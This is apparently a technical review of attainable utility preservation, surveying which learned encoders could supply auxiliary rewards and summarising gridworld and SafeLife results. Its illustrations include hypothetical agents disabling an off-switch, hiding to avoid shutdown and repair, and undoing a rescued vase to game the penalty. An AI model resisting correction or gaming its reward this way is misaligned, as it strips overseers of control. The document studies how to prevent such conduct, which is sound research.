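# Which learned representations make good auxiliary rewards for impact penalties

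## What is an auxiliary reward, and where does an encoder come in?

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's task reward, in proportion to how much an action changes the world or the agent's own options. It is meant to discourage side effects, meaning damage that doesn't show up in the task reward. One version, attainable utility preservation (AUP), measures change using auxiliary rewards, which are goals outside the agent's task. The agent estimates how well it could pursue each of these goals, and it loses reward when an action shifts the estimates. In a tiny simulated world, a designer can create these goals by assigning a random reward to each state. That doesn't work in a large world, where the usual proposal is to get the goals from an encoder, a function (normally a neural network) that turns an observation into a short list of numbers. There are many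 kinds of encoder, and they respond to different things.

Some vocabulary first. In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward over time, usually with discounting: a reward that arrives $t$ steps late counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its face value, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. (The optimal Q-function assumes the best possible policy from then on.)

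Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a corridor of three squares and an exit at each end. Stepping out of the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving down from the lowest square has an optimal Q-value of 1. Moving up from the same square has an optimal Q-value of $0.9^2 = 0.81$, because the agent can still turn round and reach the exit two steps later. The gap of 0.19 is the sort of quantity AUP works with, since it measures how much one action reduces the agent's future ability to get some reward. The gap depends on the discount, and at $\gamma = 1$ it is zero because both moves are worth 1.

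### The penalty

The designers of a factory robot might reward it for each widget it finishes. They did not think to penalize it for spilling paint, breaking a conveyor belt or injuring a worker, and no list of such side effects would ever be complete. If a can of paint stands on the fastest route to the next widget, the robot has no reason to avoid it.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the observation that accidents like these interfere with many goals at once. Paint on the floor interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with making any of its products. The goal the designers should have specified is probably one of those affected, so the agent should preserve its ability to pursue a set of other goals, even arbitrary ones. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) expresses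 the hope that an agent that stays able to optimize random goals will also stay able to optimize the correct one. This works only if the ability to do one thing correlates with the ability to do others. That is an empirical question, and early gridworld results were encouraging.

The penalized reward, in the form that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use, is

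$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

Here $R$ is the task reward and $n$ is the number of auxiliary rewards. $Q_i$ is the Q-function for the $i$-th auxiliary reward, so $Q_i(s,a)$ is the auxiliary value left after action $a$. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the no-op, the action of doing nothing. The coefficient $\lambda \geq 0$ sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task. Strictly, $Q_i$ should be the optimal Q-function. In practice it is a learned approximation, and whatever errors it contains go straight into the penalty. (The 2019 version divides by a scaling term instead of $n$, to cancel the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards.)

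Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$, $n = 2$, and the shortcut through the paint earns the robot an extra 0.4. Compared with standing still, the shortcut lowers the first auxiliary value from 10 to 0 and the second from 6 to 5. The penalty is $(0.1/2)(10 + 1) = 0.55$, so the shortcut nets −0.15. Walking around the paint earns nothing extra and leaves both values about the same, so it nets roughly 0, which is better than the shortcut.

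The penalty compares each action with the no-op, or doing nothing, at the same step, so a single effect is penalized only once and inaction is never penalized. Comparing with the starting state would penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the moving hands of a clock. Comparing with the world as it would be if the agent had never acted can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. *Conservative Agency* gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase about to fall off a conveyor belt. Without the robot the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as impact at every later step, and the robot can reduce its penalty by collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt. The stepwise comparison with the no-op avoids this. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the same comparison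 for the same reasons.

The no-op baseline has known problems, though. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, point out that for an agent driving a car, doing nothing means letting go of the wheel, so a crash looks like the least disruptive option. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) makes the related point that an agent is not penalized for damage that would also happen under the no-op.

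The penalty can also understate slow effects. Suppose the agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent is still on. If it disables the switch on the first step, the penalty is only 1, because after a single no-op it could still have disabled the switch one step later. Comparing with actual shutdown would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at $\gamma = 0.996$, the default Turner and colleagues used in 2019. Their remedy is to simulate both branches with a model for several steps before comparing them. A better encoder would not fix any of these three problems, because they all come from the comparison itself.

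The absolute value bars penalize increases as well as decreases to discourage the robot from avoiding correction, even though nobody minds a robot becoming more capable of doing the right thing. Suppose the robot predicts that if it does nothing, its designers will switch it off to repair its reward function. Hiding somewhere in the factory would raise its auxiliary values compared with being off. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage hiding, but a penalty on change in either direction would, at least when the comparison extends far enough into the future.

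*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP protects the agent's own options, and contrasts it with methods that target harm to someone else. An injury to a bystander therefore affects the penalty only if it changes what the agent could achieve on some auxiliary reward. The penalty depends heavily on which rewards are in the set, but theory gives little guidance on choosing them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes an AUP-type term in a proof about agents that keep their off-switch accessible. The proof requires only that the auxiliary utilities be diverse, but anyone running an experiment has to choose specific functions.

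### From encoder to reward

The 2019 experiments took place in grids with a few dozen states, where a designer can give every state its own random number and let the agent learn the resulting Q-functions in a table. With billions of states this breaks down. Random numbers assigned independently to states have no pattern for a neural network to generalize from, and learning the Q-function would take an absurd amount of experience. An encoder supplies the missing structure:

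$$r_w(s) = w \cdot \phi(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_d\phi_d(s)$$

The encoder $\phi$ turns the observation into $d$ latent features, and the weight vector $w$ sets how much each feature counts. Each new draw of $w$ gives another auxiliary reward from the same encoder. If one feature tracked paint on the floor and another the speed of the belt, then $w = (0.2, 0.9)$ would define a reward that depends mostly on the belt, though learned features rarely have such clear meanings. In their SafeLife work, Turner and colleagues drew each weight uniformly between 0 and 1. When the encoder had a single output, they used that output directly as the reward. In both cases they trained a separate Q-network for each auxiliary reward, so the agent practises pursuing these rewards in a preliminary phase, but only to learn how valuable its actions are under each one.

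The encoder limits which changes the penalty can detect. If a change leaves $\phi$ the same now and in every future the agent could reach, no choice of $w$ will penalize it. The penalty can still detect a change that affects $\phi$ only later. For example, a crack in a machine may have no effect on $\phi$ today and still lower an auxiliary value, because the machine will stop making widgets and $\phi$ responds to widgets. Older penalties that measured distance between states directly similarly depended on how those states were represented. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes that Armstrong and Levinstein had already stressed the need for a semantically meaningful state representation in 2017.

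An encoder can have two different, easily confused jobs in such an agent. It can define the auxiliary reward, as above, or it can supply the policy or value network with a compact version of the observation so that the agent learns its task faster. Nearly all research on encoders in reinforcement learning concerns the second job. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that this job requires features that keep whatever matters to the task and discard the rest. Their example is a self-driving car, for which the colour of the buildings is irrelevant.

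This advice may be backwards for defining an auxiliary reward. Side effects are by definition changes that the task reward leaves out, so an encoder that is good at discarding task-irrelevant detail could discard the vase. This is an inference that nobody seems to have measured, but it is a reason not to treat a high score on a control benchmark as evidence that an encoder would make a good penalty. The two jobs can also use different inputs. Turner and colleagues trained the auxiliary rewards on shrunken images of the game screen and everything else on the game's internal state. What follows is about encoders that define the auxiliary reward.

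Two other papers use "auxiliary" differently from AUP. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), the auxiliary reward is a bonus that the agent pursues alongside its task. In Echchahed and Castro, auxiliary tasks are extra predictions that a network makes during training to improve its features.

### SafeLife

Most of the direct evidence comes from SafeLife, a benchmark that Wainwright and Eckersley built on Conway's Game of Life. The world is a grid of living and dead cells that wraps around at its edges. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy a cell next to it. The cells immediately around the agent freeze while it is there, so just walking up to a moving pattern can disturb it.

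In the append task, the agent earns three points for each new living cell on a blue goal square. In the prune task, it earns one point for each red cell it removes. It loses these points if its work is undone, and gets one more for reaching the exit. Green patterns that have no effect on the reward are scattered among the goals. They are fragile, and an agent that rushes tends to destroy them. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random. The yellow patterns grow back after a disturbance, so walking through them does no lasting harm.

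The side effect score measures what has happened to the green cells by the end of an episode. It is a Wasserstein distance (also known as earth mover's distance), the least change needed to rearrange the green cells of the actual board into those of a board where the agent never acted. In Wainwright and Eckersley's definition, both boards run for another 1,000 steps and the score compares average cell densities, which reduces the effect of chance. Moving a cell by one square adds about 0.2 to the score, the amount added by longer moves levels off at 1, and each missing or surplus cell adds 1. A perfect score is 0. Turner and colleagues give 4 as the rule of thumb for disturbing one pattern, which fits the loss of a two-by-two block, a common stable pattern. Partnership on AI's *SafeLife* benchmark page instead reports side effects as the share of existing patterns disrupted, so comparing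 scores across publications requires some care.

The score uses the never-acted baseline that AUP avoids during training. That is fine for a test because the agent never receives the score and so can't game it. The benchmark's rules require any penalty to treat all cell types alike, so a designer may not tell the agent that green cells are the ones that count, or build that fact into its encoder by hand.

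### The candidates and the criteria

Six representation families could supply $\phi$:

- A random network keeps its initial weights and never trains, so its features are arbitrary mixtures of the input.
- A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder together with a decoder that has to rebuild the observation from the latent features, while a further term pushes those features towards a preset distribution.
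- A contrastive encoder learns to give similar features to related observations, such as two crops of one image or two neighbouring moments, and different features to unrelated ones.
- A self-predictive encoder learns features from which a second network can predict the features of the next few steps, with no unrelated examples to push away from.
- Successor features are the discounted sum of future latent features under some policy, and a dot product with $w$ turns them into that policy's value for $r_w$.
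- A world model learns how a latent state changes with the agent's actions, and that latent state can itself serve as $\phi$.

These are not quite rivals. Successor features need some other encoder underneath them, and many world models contain a VAE or a self-predictive encoder.

Four criteria matter for choosing among them. Coverage is the share of relevant state changes that alter at least one auxiliary value.

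Stability means that training reliably produces usable features and a Q-function the agent can learn. The main risk is collapse, where the encoder maps different observations to nearly the same output. Echchahed and Castro explain that methods without unrelated examples are prone to collapse because a constant output satisfies the training objective perfectly. Collapse would be easy to miss in an impact penalty. If $\phi$ is constant, then so is every $r_w$, and every action has the same auxiliary value (as long as none of them ends the episode). The penalty is then zero everywhere, and the agent would train as if it weren't there.

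An encoder-based penalty takes up both computing time and training experience. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues needed 8 GPU-hours per run with a VAE-based penalty, 7.5 with one based on a random projection and 6 with no penalty. The VAE condition also used 1.1 million of its 5 million training steps for preparation, before the penalty was applied.

The last criterion is the measured effect on side effects, which is only meaningful alongside the task reward because an agent that never moves gets a perfect side effect score. This criterion has the least evidence. The comparison of a VAE with a random projection in SafeLife appears to be the only published experiment that tests two of these sources in the same penalty. There seem to be no published side effect scores of this kind for contrastive encoders, self-predictive encoders, successor features or world models.

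## Are random rewards and random networks enough?

Completely random auxiliary rewards work well in small gridworlds. In larger worlds, the easiest replacement for per-state random numbers is to generate the rewards with an untrained neural network. There is decent evidence that an agent can learn values for such rewards, but it is much less clear whether those values respond strongly enough to the changes people care about.

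### A random number for every state

The tabular setup already contains a trivial encoder, the one-hot encoding. If there are $N$ states, $\phi(s)$ is a list of $N$ numbers with a 1 in the place belonging to $s$ and 0 everywhere else, so $w \cdot \phi(s)$ is $w_s$, the weight for that state. Drawing every weight uniformly between 0 and 1 gives the auxiliary rewards that Turner and colleagues used in the 2019 gridworlds. This encoding loses no information, but it doesn't capture how similar states are. Two states that differ only in where the agent stands are as far apart as two that differ in whether a worker is injured.

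The experiments used five small levels. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, for at most 20 steps, and except in Offset it earns 1 for reaching a goal square. Each level has its own side effect:

- **Options:** a crate blocks the way, and the shortest route shoves it into a corner for good.
- **Damage:** a human paces across the route, and bumping into the human removes them from the level.
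- **Correction:** an off-switch ends the episode after two steps unless the agent disables it. Disabling it is the side effect, so the best outcome here is to miss the goal.
- **Offset:** the agent earns its reward by rescuing the conveyor-belt vase described earlier, and the side effect is putting it back.
- **Interference:** a pallet is on its way to a human, and the side effect is stopping it.

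Turner and colleagues gave each agent 6,000 training episodes and, by default, 30 random rewards. The full version of AUP uses a perfect model to look nine steps ahead. The model-free version compares only the next action. Three other versions each change one design choice: one compares with the starting state, one compares with a world where the agent never acted, and one penalizes only decreases.

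| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Never-acted baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
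| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

These results are more useful for designing the comparison than for choosing rewards. An agent with no penalty passes Offset and Interference, so those levels only check that the penalty doesn't create new problems. Options and Damage test whether the auxiliary rewards register harm to an object or a person, and every penalized agent passes both. None of the failures comes from the rewards being random, but the levels are also too easy to distinguish a good source of rewards from a mediocre one.

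Turner and colleagues also varied the number of rewards and found that five sufficed. They argue that if values for different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random rewards to find one that resembles "don't have side effects". Having fewer rewards hurt performance most in Options, which has more states than the other levels (Correction has only about 19). In the blog post *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner worried that serious environments might need exponentially more rewards. A single reward was later enough in SafeLife, but it came from a trained encoder, so we can't infer from that result how many one-hot rewards a large world would need.

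Why should five arbitrary goals protect a sixth? On AXRP, an interview podcast about AI risk, Turner said that in 2019 there was no formal answer, only intuitions: an agent that dies can't pursue any goal, and one that gets faster can pursue most goals better. The blog post adds part of a formal answer. For rewards $r$ drawn at random,

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big|Q_r(s,a) - Q_r(s,\varnothing)\big| \;\geq\; \big|\mathbb{E}_r Q_r(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_r Q_r(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

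The penalty estimates the left side by sampling. The right side is the change in the agent's power, Turner's term for its average ability across all goals. An action that closes off most of the agent's options lowers nearly every value, so almost any sample will reveal it. Narrow effects are harder to detect. If an action affects only one random goal in twenty, five draws will miss it 77% of the time.

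When the discount $\gamma$ was low, the penalty discouraged ordinary movement, because the auxiliary values depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, and with per-state rewards even neighbouring squares have unrelated rewards. The best setting in Options was around 0.996; at values closer to 1, learning the auxiliary values took too much experience. Smoother rewards should make this trade-off less severe.

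### One goal for each state

Relative reachability keeps the one-hot encoder and changes the weights. Each auxiliary reward puts a weight of 1 on a single state and 0 on all others, so each goal is to reach that state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* defines the reachability $R(x;y)$ as $\gamma^k$ when the best route from $x$ to $y$ takes $k$ steps, or the expected value of this when the outcome is uncertain. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with a baseline state $s'$:

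$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\, 0\big)$$

When $\gamma = 0.99$ and a state is five steps from the baseline, the state adds about 0.05 to the sum if the agent's action moves it to ten steps away. If the action puts it out of reach, the state adds 0.95.

Older methods only checked whether the agent could return to a particular state, such as the one it started in. That check gives the same result for one broken vase as for a hundred, because neither can be undone. It also fails in Box, a level that resembles Options, because even pushing the box to the safe side is irreversible, as the agent ends up on the far side of it. Counting all the states that become unreachable solves this, since a box in a corner rules out far more of them. Across three levels, relative reachability and attainable utility both came close to the best possible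 score with the stepwise baseline. Turner and colleagues likewise attribute the two failures of relative reachability in their table to its baseline and to ignoring increases. So in small worlds it seems to matter little whether the goals are single states or random mixtures of them.

The bonus in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* also uses goal states, drawn uniformly from all possible states. In a deterministic environment, the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability if it includes a baseline policy. The paper compares an exact version of the bonus with a learned one, in which a small network turns the current state and the goal state into five numbers each and combines them with a dot product. One test uses a variant of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the agent collects coins and can get boxes stuck on the way. With two boxes, an ordinary agent caused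 2 side effects per episode, an agent with the exact bonus caused none, and one with the learned bonus caused 0.53. With three boxes, the exact version ran out of memory, while the ordinary agent caused 3 side effects and the agent with the learned bonus caused 1.04.

Exact reachability needs a value for every pair of states. A board of just 25 cells, each alive or dead, has $2^{25}$ states, about 34 million, and therefore about $10^{15}$ pairs. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* suggests using a set of representative states instead. AUP requires less computation because it needs only one Q-function per auxiliary reward, however many states there are. But the agent still has to learn each Q-function, which is hard when the reward for each state is random.

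### When states stop repeating

A SafeLife level probably has millions of states, and any one of them could be the best state under a per-state random reward. Because these rewards are independent, a neural network can at best predict the average reward for any state it hasn't seen. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, it would give every action a value of about $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$. The true penalty might be large, but the learned penalty would consist of approximation error.

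Single-state goals have a different problem, which is that states in a large environment rarely repeat, so a reward for being in one exact state is almost always zero. *Proto-Value Networks* (Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) points this out and instead gave a reward of 1 whenever the current screen of an Atari video game belonged to a randomly chosen set. One version chose the sets with a hash function, whose output can change when a single pixel does, so it comes close to giving every state a separate random number. The other version used random neural networks, which tend to put similar screens in the same set. Networks trained to predict values for the hash rewards learned much less useful features than those trained on the random-network rewards, but better features than an untrained network has. The experiment scored features by how well an agent later played with them, so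 it is only indirect evidence about how accurate the values were.

### Frozen random functions

A random function can avoid this problem if it gives similar rewards to similar observations. The simplest is a random linear projection, which multiplies every pixel by its own random weight and adds up the results. If the weights are independent with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, then replacing image $x$ with image $x'$ changes the reward by an amount whose average square is

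$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot x' - w \cdot x)^2\big] = \sigma^2 \lVert x' - x \rVert^2$$

On average, then, the response depends only on how much the picture changes. A change to 400 pixels typically moves the reward ten times as far as an equally strong change to 4 pixels, even if the 400 pixels show a light coming on and the 4 show a broken vase. With normally distributed weights, there is also about an 8% chance that a given change moves a particular projection less than a tenth as far as is typical. Using several projections makes it less likely that they all miss a change, but they all still tend to respond more to larger visual changes.

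Auxiliary values partly correct for this because they add up future rewards. Suppose breaking the vase lowers every later reward by 0.01, while flicking on the light raises the reward by 0.5 for one step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, breaking the vase lowers the auxiliary value by $0.01/(1-0.99) = 1$, twice the effect of the light. But the Q-network has to learn that small difference in reward accurately, and the usual squared-error training puts far more weight on fitting large swings.

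A frozen convolutional network is a somewhat better random function for images. It slides small random filters across the picture and combines their outputs over several layers, so its features depend on local patterns, not just individual pixels. Nearly identical pictures still get nearly identical features. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) treats this similarity as a limitation because its analysis assumes that the network outputs for different states are independent. For an auxiliary reward, the similarity is an advantage because it allows a Q-network to generalize.

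A random network's weights never change, so training can't make its features collapse, and the auxiliary reward can't drift while the agent is learning its value. Drift was a practical concern in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents to seek out whatever they predicted badly and measured the prediction error in several feature spaces. The paper rated random features as stable but only "maybe" sufficient, because they might lose something important. It rated VAE features as roughly sufficient but unstable, because they change throughout training. Designers can avoid this by training the VAE first and then freezing it, but unlike a random network, a VAE needs training images. If designers collect those images by acting randomly, most will come from near the starting point.

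Random features did well in practice. Agents using them outscored a randomly acting agent in 70% of Atari games, compared with 75% for agents using features trained to identify which action the agent had taken. VAE features did no better than either and were somewhat unstable. Burda and colleagues suggest that random features work where the images are simple, as in Atari games. They also found that learned features carried over better to new levels of Super Mario Bros.

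A random network can still produce a nearly constant output if its input isn't rescaled, because its frozen weights can't adapt to an unusual range of pixel values. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) warn of this in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. To prevent it, they subtract each pixel's running average, divide by its standard deviation and clip the result to ±5. In an impact penalty, it would be safer to fix these statistics before training, since a running average would bring the drift back.

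Rescaling also gives rare changes more weight. If one pixel is lit in half of all frames and another in 1% of them, then after rescaling, switching on the first changes the input by 2 and switching on the second changes it by about 5 (it would be 10 without the cut-off). This could help when the rare change matters, such as a vase breaking, but it would equally amplify a rare flicker that doesn't matter.

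*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) replaces the random network with one that keeps training. The trained network's features for different states move further apart, which suggests that a random network gives many states similar features. The drawback is that the target changes over time.

### Learning values for random-network rewards

Outside impact penalties, researchers have trained value functions on random rewards for several purposes. A second network must be able to learn the random network's output from examples. Random network distillation relies on this, training a predictor to copy a frozen random network and treating the remaining error as a sign of novelty. Using handwritten digits, Burda and colleagues found that the error on one kind of digit fell as the predictor saw more examples of it. The target has no noise because the output is a fixed function of the observation,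 but the error stays high on unfamiliar pictures. By analogy, auxiliary values could be least reliable just after an unusual kind of damage.

An agent can also learn to pursue these rewards. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Behavior Extraction via Random Intent Priors*, relabelled recorded behaviour with rewards from random networks and trained one agent on each reward. The agents learned varied behaviours, some close to expert level on tasks that nobody had specified. The training method kept each agent close to the recorded behaviour, so their success was partly due to the recordings.

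Farebrother and colleagues' main method learned the value of each random reward for an agent that acts at random. When they switched to the value of the best possible behaviour, the resulting features led to much lower median scores in Atari games. They think the likely causes are overestimated values and recordings that miss the relevant states. AUP needs the value of the best possible behaviour, which is harder to learn.

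A related baseline in the same study, which rewarded changes in a random network's output and also learned the values of the best behaviour, gave very uneven results. In the game Alien, its features led to a score of 105, against 404 for an untrained network. In Bank Heist, its features led to 1,036, against 7 for the untrained network. Basing the penalty on random behaviour could make learning easier, but the penalty would then measure how much reward an agent acting randomly would collect, which is a poor guide to what a competent agent could still achieve.

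The number of rewards also matters if they share one network. In the same Atari study, a network twice the standard width did best with 10 random rewards, and one eight times the standard width did best with 50 to 100. Separate Q-networks, like those Turner and colleagues used in SafeLife, keep the rewards from competing for a shared network but require more computation for each added reward.

Random rewards may also keep a value network's features from collapsing. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) proves, for a simplified model of training, that a network's features can shrink to nothing when a task gives no reward, and that also predicting values for random rewards prevents this. In experiments in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), random rewards helped specifically in games where the real reward is rare. These findings concern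 the network that learns the values, so they don't show a way to protect a trained encoder from collapsing.

There is also some theory on whether random rewards cover the goals people care about. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning that Transfers using Random Features*, learn how much of each random reward a given sequence of actions will collect. They then approximate a new reward as a weighted sum of the random ones, and the same weights give its value:

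$$r \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k r_k \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k Q_k$$

The equation holds only when every value refers to the same future actions. In that case, an action that changes none of the $Q_k$ by more than $\delta$ can't change $Q$ by more than about $\delta\sum_k |w_k|$, even if the agent doesn't know $r$. This doesn't justify AUP, because AUP uses optimal values, where each reward has its own best plan, and those don't add up this way.

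The theorem also requires many random rewards. Leaving out constants and logarithms, $K$ has to grow like $1/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ for an error of $\varepsilon$, which is a million at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The theorem therefore can't explain why five rewards were enough in a gridworld.

Hu and colleagues prove a similar result that needs fewer rewards, roughly the square root of the number of recorded steps (again leaving out constants and logarithms). But their result bounds only the average error over the recorded data. If broken vases hardly ever appear in that data, a combination of random rewards can be badly wrong about them and still satisfy the bound.

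## How well does a variational autoencoder work in SafeLife?

In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested a penalty based on a variational autoencoder (VAE) on four SafeLife tasks. It reduced side effects on all of them, by about a quarter to almost three quarters. On three of the tasks, a much simpler penalty on any change to the board prevented side effects about as well or better, though it reduced reward more. It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the autoencoder, because the comparison with a random projection has several flaws.

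### What the autoencoder learns

A VAE's encoder turns an image $x$ into a mean and a spread for each latent feature. The VAE then draws a random $z$ from the normal distribution with that mean and spread, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from $z$. Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham (2019), in *The continuous Bernoulli*, set out the objective, which for a single image is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p_0(z)\big)$$

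The first term is high when the decoder gives the true image a high probability. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the encoder's distribution for this image, $q$, moves away from a preset one, $p_0$, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the encoder outputs mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image, the penalty is zero, but $z$ contains no information about the image. With one latent feature, a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 give a penalty of about 3.8, so they improve the objective only if they raise the first term by more than that. Because the first term is a sum over all the pixels, a single feature will tend to follow whatever changes large parts of the screen.

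Turner and colleagues used a variant for images in shades of grey, the continuous Bernoulli VAE. Many VAEs have a decoder that outputs a number $p$ between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and they score it with a formula meant for pixels that are either fully on or fully off. If the brightness $x$ can be anything from 0 to 1, that formula no longer describes a proper probability distribution. The corrected score for one pixel is

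$$x\log p + (1-x)\log(1-p) + \log C(p), \qquad C(p) = \frac{2\tanh^{-1}(1-2p)}{1-2p}$$

The last term is the correction. $C(p)$ has its minimum of 2 at $p = 0.5$, reaches about 4.7 at $p = 0.99$, and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The correction therefore favours decoders that predict clearly light or dark pixels, and Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham got visibly sharper pictures of handwritten digits with it. It matters more for images that are almost black and white, because their pixel values are near 0 or 1, where $C(p)$ is largest. Turner and colleagues report no comparison with an ordinary VAE, so it isn't clear whether the variant affects the penalty.

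They call the resulting auxiliary reward "randomly generated", and the randomness comes from the training run. The preset bell curve is symmetric, so an encoder and its mirror image, with every output multiplied by −1, satisfy the objective equally well. If the encoder's output happened to track how crowded the screen is, chance would determine whether crowded or empty screens got the higher auxiliary reward.

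### How the training works

Each run used a set of eight randomly generated levels. For the first 100,000 steps, 12,500 in each level, the agent acted at random and stored its observations. Turner and colleagues shrank the full 350-by-350-pixel colour images of the game screen, converted them to brightness values and trained the VAE on them. The VAE had only one latent feature, and the encoder's output became the auxiliary reward.

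For the next million steps, an agent trained to make that number as large as possible, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. PPO normally also learns a value for each state, but Turner and colleagues had it learn a value for each action instead, which gave them the auxiliary Q-function. These are values under the agent's own policy, so they approximate the optimal values only as well as the agent learned to maximize the number. The discount was 0.97, which means that a reward 100 steps away counts for about 5% as much as an immediate one. The best gridworld setting, 0.996, gives distant rewards much more weight.

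For the remaining 3.9 million steps, a new agent trained on the penalized task reward. The auxiliary Q-function stayed fixed, and the coefficient $\lambda$ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1. The gradual rise lets the agent learn the task first and then find less disruptive ways to do it. If $\lambda$ is high before the agent finds one, the agent stops acting, because the no-op never incurs a penalty.

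Turner and colleagues compared the VAE penalty with four alternatives:

- PPO with no penalty.
- A deep Q-network (DQN), another standard algorithm, also with no penalty.
- The same kind of AUP penalty with a random projection of the shrunken screen as its auxiliary reward.
- A state-change penalty, roughly the number of cells that differ from the start of the level. It needs no encoder and no auxiliary values.

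A run with the VAE penalty took 8 GPU-hours, compared with 7.5 for the projection, so training the autoencoder adds little compute. The state-change penalty took no more GPU time than plain PPO, while DQN took 16 GPU-hours. Most of the extra time over plain PPO is common to the VAE and projection penalties, and Turner and colleagues single out processing the screen images as computationally demanding.

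### Results on the four tasks

Three of the tasks are versions of append, where the agent builds patterns on goal squares. Append-still-easy is the simplest, append-still has more green cells to avoid, and append-spawn adds yellow-cell spawners. In the fourth task, prune-still-easy, the agent removes red cells. For most conditions, Turner and colleagues averaged over 18 runs per task, across four sets of levels.

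| Task | VAE penalty, compared with PPO | Random projection | State-change penalty | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% of the side effects, more reward | same side effects as DQN, less reward than VAE | few side effects, less reward than VAE | slow, but ends with more reward than VAE |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% of the side effects, similar reward | same as PPO on both | far fewer side effects than VAE, less reward | similar reward to PPO |
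| append-still | 63% of the side effects, less reward | slightly worse than VAE on both | fewer side effects than VAE, less reward | more reward than VAE |
| append-spawn | 39% of the side effects, 111% of the reward | contradictory reports | usually no reward | very poor |

The state-change penalty did well on the three still tasks because nothing in those levels moves unless the agent disturbs it. The number of changed cells in them is almost the same as the side effect score, so the penalty comes close to optimizing that score directly. In append-spawn, the yellow cells keep changing whatever the agent does. The agent with the state-change penalty wandered erratically there and usually earned nothing, while the VAE penalty had one of its best results. This task is more informative for most purposes because real environments also change by themselves.

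The VAE penalty also lets the agent earn more because it is lenient about changes that are easy to undo. For auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, if the agent can get from either of two states to the other within $k$ steps, then Turner and colleagues prove that their optimal values can't differ by more than

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.97$, this limit is 1 for a change the agent can reverse in one step, about 8.7 for one that takes ten steps to reverse, and about 33 for an irreversible change. AUP therefore penalizes pushing a crate out of the way only slightly, whereas the state-change penalty applies until the agent puts the crate back. The proof concerns optimal values, so it applies to the SafeLife agent only to the extent that its learned values are accurate.

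The exact percentages are not very reliable. In an earlier version of the paper, which had only three trials per task, the agent with the VAE penalty had less than 5% of PPO's side effects in append-still-easy, compared with 27.8% in the published version. In append-still, it finished episodes in half as many steps as PPO in the earlier version, but in the published version it needed about 780 steps and PPO needed 472. The final value of $\lambda$ may also have changed, since the earlier version gives it as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. Even so, the reversal in append-still suggests that the results depend heavily on which levels the generator happens to produce, and the published results for each set of levels suggest the same. A reviewer of Turner and colleagues' submission had already complained that several of the results overlapped heavily.

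### Is it better than a random projection?

At face value, the table shows that the VAE beats the projection on the three still tasks, though only slightly in append-still. Turner and colleagues suggest that the encoder perhaps gives the reward more structure than a random projection does. This reading of the results has three problems.

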